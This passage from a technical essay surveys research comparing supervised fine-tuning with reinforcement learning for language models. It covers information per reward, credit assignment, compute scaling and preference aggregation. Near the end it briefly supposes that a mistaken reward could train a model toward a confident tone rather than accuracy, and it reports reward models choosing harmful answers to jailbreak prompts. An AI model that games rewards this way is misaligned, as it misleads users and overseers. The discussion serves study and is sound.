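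"Simple" here means easy to learn from examples, not necessarily easy for a person to judge. A research plan may be hard in both respects, if recognising the best first experiment takes the same judgement as designing it. The hypothesis then predicts that training against a learned reward would do little better than training directly on the same judgements. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to grow on tasks that need long planning but have simple criteria for success, though they did not test this.

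The puzzle also applies less when a program provides the rewards. When the checker in the card game evaluates a new equation, it provides a judgement that the demonstrations did not contain. Some of the advantage that Chu and colleagues found may therefore come from this additional information.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

If rewards are simpler to learn than policies, learning a reward from the demonstrations may work better than copying them. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's outputs score higher than the learner's, then trains the learner to increase that reward. In a maze, it might infer from the expert's paths that the aim is to reach the exit. The learner could then find the exit from places the expert never visited.

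A related method called SPIN treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison and the model's own answer as the loser. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of SPIN the average update is exactly the same as in SFT. The part that comes from the model's own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

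because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers is therefore not enough to improve on SFT. The benefit has to come from somewhere else, such as a reward that is simpler than the behaviour it explains. Swamy and colleagues cite several experiments in which interactive methods of this kind did outperform SFT.

A reward inferred this way still depends on the expert, so if the expert consistently makes a mistake, the reward will probably favour it. The reward model may also learn to distinguish the expert's outputs from the model's by length or layout. This would repeat the problem with models trained to imitate ChatGPT, which picked up its style more readily than its accuracy.

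### Better demonstrations

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The SFT model's performance again collapsed when the instructions changed. To find out why, they told the model to answer with numbers in Sokoban, while the game still accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model did almost as well as in ordinary Sokoban, so it could still play but was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied during training.

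Lin and colleagues improved SFT's generalisation by varying the training prompts. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained the new words in the prompt. In the card game, they used several values for the jack, queen and king. SFT then handled new commands and card values well, and its performance on the original versions stayed high. This is evidence against the claim that SFT necessarily memorises. However, varying the prompts also makes the test easier, because the model learns that the rules can change. The model that Chu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning improved under new rules after training on only one set. Lin and colleagues also found that keeping the model close to its starting point helped less than varying the prompts, so the distance a model moves during training, which explains forgetting so well, is apparently not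 the main problem here.

Even with varied prompts, models trained only on correct moves for a six-by-six grid with one box did much worse on larger grids or with two boxes. Demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each move helped considerably, and combining them with varied prompts matched or surpassed reinforcement learning. However, these demonstrations came from a Qwen model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on the same task. SFT and reinforcement learning were therefore not compared on matched data, and SFT takes less compute only if the teacher's training is left out.

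Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data most closely, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained the same Qwen model on the same mathematics problems with both methods, then tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did as well in mathematics but worse on the other benchmarks. But reinforcement learning had seen far more examples, because it generates eight solutions per problem. When SFT used about 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, it came close to reinforcement learning. When about 98,000 incorrect solutions were added, which also matched the computation spent on updates, the two methods did equally well. It is surprising that training on incorrect solutions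 helped, but many of them may contain correct intermediate steps.

SFT on the best dataset produced better results than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that dataset came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained. Hou and colleagues have therefore shown that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning finds, but they haven't shown that SFT could replace reinforcement learning in finding it. The scores on other benchmarks may also partly reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the SFT model that learned from a stronger Qwen model scored 1.1%, far below chance. It is more likely that the scoring program couldn't parse the model's answers than that the model had lost that much knowledge.

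Short training runs can make SFT look worse at generalising than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance outside the training domain first fell, then recovered and improved as training continued. Training on checked solutions with long reasoning helped generalisation, and training on low-quality solutions hurt it. But safety got worse as reasoning improved. This is a serious qualification for alignment, since a model can generalise well in mathematics while becoming less reliable at declining harmful requests.

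### Changing the loss

Other researchers keep the demonstrations and change how much each token counts. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) starts by rewriting the SFT update for a demonstration $y^*$ as if it came from reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

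The term $\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]$ is a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. SFT divides this reward by the probability of the answer, so the least likely demonstrations get the largest weights. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. The ordinary loss pushes up the logit of a token with probability $p$ in proportion to $1 - p$, while DFT pushes it up in proportion to $p(1 - p)$. DFT therefore reduces the push from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5.

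This protects the model from being pulled towards text it would hardly ever write, but an unlikely token may be the very step that the demonstration is meant to teach. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, try to distinguish the two cases by measuring how much the problem statement helps to predict each token. Let $p_0$ be the starting model's probability for the token given the problem and the solution so far, and $p_0^-$ its probability when the problem is left out. The score is

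$$c = \frac{\log p_0 - \log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-}$$

with negative values set to 0. If the problem raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, then $c$ is about 0.85. If the probability is 0.5 either way, the token follows from the earlier text and $c$ is 0. Their method, CIG-SFT (for conditional information gain), gives tokens with a higher $c$ more weight. It still limits the weight of tokens that the model finds improbable. With the researchers' settings, a token with a current probability of 0.01 gets at most about a fifth of its ordinary SFT weight, so the method only partly solves the problem.

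Gu and colleagues tested these methods on a small Qwen model already specialised in mathematics. The table gives average percentage scores over six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 13.8 | 42.3 |
| DFT | 26.3 | 49.0 |
| GRPO | 28.0 | 56.2 |
| DAPO | 30.5 | 57.7 |
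| CIG-SFT | 31.5 | 58.6 |

All the methods started from the same model, and the SFT variants used the same 30,000 demonstrations. The comparison with reinforcement learning did not match data or computation, because GRPO and DAPO train on answers the model generates during training. The one-point lead over DAPO is too small to mean much. The benchmarks cover only mathematics, so they don't test whether the model performs well when the rules change.

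### How much of the gap comes from the demonstrations?

In this last experiment, ordinary SFT trailed DAPO by 16.7 points. Changing only the loss to DFT closed three-quarters of that gap, and CIG-SFT closed all of it, without any new demonstrations. The usual SFT training method therefore accounts for most of the gap in this case, and the frozen prompts account for much of the collapse in the card game. These are favourable cases for SFT, since the models probably had most of the necessary skills already. CIG-SFT gained less than 3 points when demonstrations increased from 1,000 to 100,000, which suggests it was mainly bringing out abilities the model already had.

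The remaining problem, getting suitable demonstrations, is harder to solve by changing the loss. The demonstrations that matched reinforcement learning on harder puzzles and on other kinds of reasoning came wholly or largely from models trained by reinforcement learning. Their solutions were correct and also close to what the learner might have written. A human expert can write correct solutions but has no easy way to make them resemble the learner's own, and writing eight solutions to every problem would be very expensive. In ordinary practice, reinforcement learning still often has the advantage. In legal translation, for example, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that it consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning. For complex tasks, the main weakness of demonstrations themselves is the difficulty of producing enough suitable ones, and so far the most suitable have often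 come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

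## How much can a model learn from one reward per attempt?

Reinforcement learning doesn't require developers to write demonstrations, but the model has to make many attempts, and each attempt may receive only a single number as its reward. On a maths problem that takes thousands of tokens to solve, that number may be just a 1 or a 0. Several researchers have used information theory to estimate how much a model can learn this way. Their estimates are very low and hard to reconcile with how much reinforcement learning has improved models, so it matters what they measure.

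### The information in a pass or a fail

Information theory measures an outcome by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose a model passes a task with probability $p$, its pass rate. A pass then carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The average per attempt is

$$I(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

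On average, no learning method can extract more than this from a pass-or-fail reward. By contrast, if a task has a single correct answer and the model gives it probability $p$, a demonstration of that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
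| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 |

When the model passes more than half the time, the reward gives more information than the demonstration. At a pass rate of 0.001, the demonstration gives almost 900 times as much as the reward.

A model may have to do most of its learning at pass rates so low that rewards carry little information. An untrained model that guesses one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is right about once in 100,000 tries. Reaching certainty from there takes five tenfold improvements, and four of them happen at pass rates below 10%. If each takes about the same amount of computation, as the power laws of pretraining suggest, then most of the computation is spent below 10%. This assumption is rough, but it helps explain why language models aren't taught to write from scratch with rewards alone.

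At very low pass rates, the usual training methods often get no signal. Because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, a problem whose attempts all pass or all fail contributes nothing to the update. With 16 attempts per group, nearly all groups contain both a pass and a fail at a 50% pass rate, but only 15% do at a 1% pass rate, and fewer than 2% do at 0.1%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they left groups that all passed or all failed out of each batch. They also got better results when they stopped training on problems that the model already passed at least 90% of the time.

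Developers therefore use pretraining and demonstrations to raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning. *CoScale-RL* (2026) does this problem by problem, gathering more demonstrations for problems the model can't yet solve and moving each problem to reinforcement learning once the model solves it often enough. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes theoretical arguments that later training can succeed only if the pretrained model already assigns enough probability to good responses.

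If rewards mostly strengthen what a model already does, training should narrow its range of methods. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and sorting its solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, since 16 answers have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time. On BoxNet, a task that the starting model rarely solved, reinforcement learning also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. On mathematics benchmarks, that share fell more often than it rose.

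### From bits per attempt to bits per token

Rewards compare much less favourably with demonstrations when attempts are long. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared the two per token in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, the most that a token of pretraining text can carry. For a model that knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can guess much of the text from context, Ord puts it at about 3.

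He checks this against GPT-4, which he assumes has about $10^{12}$ parameters, or $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits of storage, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of text. That makes 3 bits of storage per token. The agreement is weak evidence, since OpenAI has not published these figures and a model may not use all its storage.

For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from the length of the model's reasoning. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and a later version used about 23,000. One bit after 10,000 tokens averages 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token in pretraining. On software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, he guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt. Each token then yields at most a millionth of a bit, three million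 times less than in pretraining, which Ord rounds to a factor of a million. These figures assume a pass rate of 50%. At 1%, the gap would be 12 times larger.

So learning becomes less efficient as attempts get longer. If the number of bits per attempt stays the same, an attempt ten times as long takes about ten times as much work for each bit. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model training on month-long projects would learn just one bit a month.

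The totals for whole training runs are small too. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts at most 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) of information from 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without demonstrations, made 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each would provide at most two-thirds of a megabyte.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. The lab used its estimate to predict that even a small adapter would match training all the parameters in reinforcement learning. The smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, far more than it should need to store 320,000 bits, and it did match full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics. In SFT, small adapters fell behind once the dataset became too large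 for them. These results support the estimate that the rewards contain little information, but they also show that a model can improve substantially with that little.

### Finding the step that mattered

A single reward also doesn't show which of the model's choices caused the outcome. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic question. From the reward, the model can learn that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. The lab compares this to learning chess without a coach, where a player finds out who won but not which moves decided the game.

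The policy-gradient update shows where the difficulty comes from. Since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

$$A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage $A$. If one wrong digit ruins a solution of 10,000 tokens, training also lowers the probability of the 9,999 tokens that were fine. These errors cancel out over many attempts, because harmless steps appear in passing attempts as well as failing ones. If a step raises the chance of passing from 50% to 60%, seeing the difference clearly (at two standard errors) takes about 200 attempts with the step and 200 without it. If the step raises the chance only to 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each.

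On long tasks, most steps probably have small effects of this kind. The calculation is pessimistic, though, because training doesn't have to determine the value of each step separately. Many small updates in roughly the right direction can add up, and what the model learns about a step in one problem carries over to similar steps in others.

Credit assignment would remain a problem even if the reward carried more bits. A mark from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. Developers can have a grader score each step, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that this takes extra computation.

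On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, so its results give some idea of how much detailed feedback helps. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). On-policy distillation raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. When the lab tried to reproduce this, distillation raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

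These figures don't include training the teacher. It is also uncertain how much the teacher's detailed grading contributes. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds that the teacher's scores are very noisy and attributes the student's improvement mainly to suppressing low-probability tokens.

### Are a few relevant bits enough?

Ord warns against reading too much into the numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less, both from rewards and in pretraining. Rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always more useful for the task than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum, which is the kind of detail pretraining data contains.

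Ord still considers a factor of a million too large to ignore, and suspects that it results in narrower abilities. DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at the games they trained on, but their skill transferred little to other games. He expects reinforcement learning to make language models very good at the tasks developers choose, but to improve them less at other tasks than pretraining did.

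The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning on mathematics improves performance on other tasks. Hou and colleagues found that it raised the average score on other reasoning benchmarks by 10 points. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse.

Some bits are more valuable than others, which may explain much of the puzzle. A proof can begin with "Let" or "Suppose", and SFT trains the model to prefer whichever word the author happened to choose, while a reward for correctness depends only on whether the proof is correct. Hou and colleagues compared SFT on correct solutions with reinforcement learning that produced the same number of them, and SFT came close to reinforcement learning but did not match it. If the amount of signal per token were decisive, SFT should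 have far outperformed reinforcement learning.

A few bits can also be enough when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. If a model is right 40% of the time, singling out its good answers takes $\log_2(1/0.4) \approx 1.3$ bits. For an answer that the model gives once in a million tries, it takes 20 bits, and a reward at that pass rate carries about 0.00002 bits, so the model would need roughly a million attempts. This is consistent with reinforcement learning improving strong models quickly and depending on a good starting point. The ceiling still applies to tasks that the starting model almost never completes, which probably include many long and difficult ones.

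### Training thirteen parameters

If demonstrations consist largely of irrelevant detail, then a model that has little room to store new information should learn better from rewards. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with an extreme form of LoRA that they call TinyLoRA. To a frozen weight matrix $W$, it adds the update

$$\Delta W = U \Sigma\, (v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\, V^\top$$

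The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the largest components of $W$'s singular value decomposition, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. With 13 numbers at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 school math problems in GSM8K. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with four attempts per problem, three passes through the data and a reward for a correct final answer. They tuned the learning rate for each update size. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

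| Trained parameters | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 83 | 91 |
| 120 | 84 | 95 |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning, and worked best with at least a million trained parameters. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning did better than SFT, but the size of the gains is less certain because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The text accompanying this comparison gives 76%, which would mean that reinforcement learning added 15 points and SFT added 7. A table elsewhere in the paper gives 88.2%, taken from earlier work, which would mean that reinforcement learning added about 3 points and SFT made the model worse.

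In a second experiment, the researchers used only reinforcement learning, trained on harder problems, and averaged the scores over six mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 40.3. It scored 50.1 after training 13 parameters, 53.2 after training 196, and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them.

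A new ability to do mathematics is very unlikely to fit in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The demonstrations differed from what the model would have written itself, which could account for part of SFT's disadvantage.

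The experiment supports the idea that SFT uses storage on irrelevant detail, but it measures the size of the update, not the number of attempts needed to find it. The rewards from the first experiment's 90,000 attempts could have carried up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the 13 parameters could hold.

### How performance grows with computation

Calculations of information can't show how quickly a model improves in practice. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated this from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, o1's score on AIME rose from about 33% to 66%. When it gave the model 100 times as much computation to answer each question (inference), mostly by letting it reason for longer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning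 therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. A later chart fits this well, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in computation as training progressed from o1 to o3.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At exactly 33 points per factor of 100, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,000 times the computation. A small change in the slope changes the result this much because the slope determines an exponent.

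Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier studies had estimated that 100 times as much pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is equivalent to 1,000 times as much inference. Since Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, matching that step would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. The early increases were still practical because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same step multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord expected other developers to reach it soon.

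Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, agrees with Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that no amount of inference would have achieved before. It mainly objects that the 10,000-fold estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on company charts. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as a standard GRPO recipe, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If the slope doubled for the largest models too, Ord's factor would fall from 10,000 to 100.

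Epoch AI also expects the cost of long reasoning to matter less over time, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the saving in money was only about threefold. Ord's measurements come from models more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to current training methods.

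Khatri and colleagues provide much more detailed measurements, from experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. For a fixed model and set of training problems, the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of computation $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (R_{\max} - R_0)\, \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to make half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 2$, close to one of their estimates, a model has made 90% of its total gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times, so further computation adds almost nothing.

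They used such curves to forecast how long runs would progress from their early results. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted its progress up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The forecasts are for performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, almost all of them mathematics. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves and found that the accuracy of the predictions depends on the mix of training data and the subject of the test.

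Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling where a performance curve flattens moves when developers change the training method. In one set of runs, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though the same change mattered little for this model once they had made their other improvements. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. The ceiling therefore depends on the combination of model, data and training recipe. The experiments don't show whether some higher ceiling applies to every method that uses one reward per attempt.

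Smooth curves may not appear in every setting. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller agents, without language models, on two computer games. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, but a chess-style rating, based on how often one agent outscores another, rose steadily with the logarithm of computation, and the trend held for runs up to 100 times larger. However, in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with computation, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws will not exist for every environment. Extending a curve from school mathematics to month-long projects would be risky.

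### From abilities to alignment

Nearly all this evidence concerns abilities that a program can check. The formula for a pass or fail also applies when a person judges whether an answer was honest or harmful, and a choice between two answers carries at most one bit too. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine carries at most $\log_2(9!) \approx 18.5$ bits, so the rankings for all 33,207 prompts contained less than 80 kilobytes of information. Yet labellers clearly preferred the model trained on these rankings to the SFT model. A small amount of information can evidently change how a model responds across a very wide range of requests.

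A reward model can give finely graded scores to as many answers as developers like. This removes the shortage of bits per attempt but not the shortage of human judgements, which are usually the scarce resource in alignment. Curves that relate performance to computation don't measure how many human judgements an improvement requires.

The defence that rewards carry few but relevant bits also depends on the reward measuring the right thing, which it nearly does in school mathematics. If a labeller rewards a confident tone instead of accuracy, the reward is just as concentrated, but on the wrong target. The 13-parameter experiment suggests that a small but consistent signal can considerably change a strong model's behaviour, and a consistent error in the reward may be such a signal.

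Training a model to be reliable is even harder. If a model behaves badly once in 1,000 attempts, a reward for good behaviour carries 0.011 bits per attempt, the same as the reward for a task that the model passes once in 1,000 attempts. More than 98% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no bad behaviour and so contribute nothing to a GRPO update. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems with a pass rate of 90% or more, which saved computation for problems from which the model had more to learn. In safety training, the same rule would discard prompts on which the model rarely fails, although those failures may be serious. Developers can instead search for prompts that make the bad behaviour more common, but they first have to know what kind of failure to look for.

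## What is lost when a judgement is reduced to one number?

Developers could in principle make up for a shortage of information with enough attempts and raters. But some judgements don't fit into a single score, and collecting more of them doesn't help, as an example with just three raters can show.

### A cycle that no score can reproduce

Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C to the same prompt. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To reproduce these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, a reward can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majorities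 are transitive, meaning they contain no such cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts that raters split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one. Adding more raters with the same mix of opinions would not change this. Equal rewards also leave the policy unchanged. If the starting model writes A nine times out of ten, it still does so after training, although two-thirds of the raters prefer C to A. The average loss per comparison is 0.69, against 0.64 for a model that predicts the true odds, a difference small enough that a developer could mistake it for noise.

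One person's preferences can also form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, someone who always picks the answer that is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity can end up in the cycle above, with the three criteria replacing the three raters.

Psychologists have long asked how often people's preferences are really cyclic. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found intransitive choices in human preference data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models, which now often act as judges. If a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 70% of the time (the Bradley–Terry model predicts 84%). The models' choices violated this minimum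 significantly for every combination of model and dataset, so a single ranking plus noise doesn't explain them. The choices need not be cyclic, however, because a judge could violate the minimum and still prefer A to C 60% of the time.

### Raters with different aims

Even where scores can reproduce the majorities, they may rank answers in a way that nobody intended. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that if the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate across all opponents.

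Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, which gives it an average of 70% and the highest reward. If C is left out, A gets the higher reward. An answer's reward therefore depends partly on which other answers the raters saw. Scoring answers by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known failure of that method that it can pass over an answer that beats every other. B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but no developer decided to favour compromise answers.

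Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers each high-income student's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 10. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, yet four in five comparisons favour leaving it out. Each comparison records which answer a student prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the ranking by average benefit. Hidden context does much less harm if it adds the same kind of random error to every answer, as careless raters might.

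Real choices carry some information about how strong a preference is, because people choose more consistently when the difference matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this helps in the worst case. If users choose the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time, and each user makes one comparison, then for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average benefit. As users' choices become more consistent, the worst case for RLHF becomes at least about twice as bad as this limit. With a cap on the KL divergence, it can become exponentially bad. These are worst-case bounds, not estimates of what happens in practice.

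Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context on one real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the more harmless answer in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
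|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the researchers' proposed remedy. The reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, which should be wide when raters with different aims would disagree. This change alone made the jailbreak result worse, but the result improved when the researchers judged each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. The figures describe the reward models' choices, and a chatbot trained on these rewards might behave differently.

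### Is one reward enough for any goal?

Reinforcement learning researchers have also disputed the use of single rewards more generally. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that was rewarded only for the result of each game and discovered new opening sequences in Go. This hypothesis is about how abilities arise, and a system could become very able while pursuing the wrong goal. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from the "reward hypothesis", the idea that rewards can represent every goal. The reward hypothesis matters more for alignment, and they do claim that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

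Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs. Suppose answer X gets 10 for helpfulness and 0 for caution, Y gets 0 and 10, and Z gets 4 for both. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on caution, X scores $10w$, Y scores $10(1-w)$ and Z always scores 4. Either X or Y scores at least 5, so no weighting selects Z, even for a user who wants some of each. But if each answer is scored by the lower of its two marks, which is also a single number, Z wins with 4 against 0 for X and Y. The objection therefore applies to developers who add up criteria with fixed weights, but not to a person who gives each answer one overall mark, because that person can combine the criteria in any way.

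Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent a strict priority, such as a rule that no gain in helpfulness can justify any loss of safety. This is true when the criteria vary continuously, but with whole marks from 1 to 5, the score 10 × safety + helpfulness ranks any two answers correctly. Training, however, maximises the average score over many answers. Losing one safety point in 1% of answers lowers that average by 0.1, which a 0.2 rise in average helpfulness outweighs. A larger weight on safety makes such exchanges rarer but doesn't rule them out. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) therefore recommends constraints or strict orderings where a priority has to hold.

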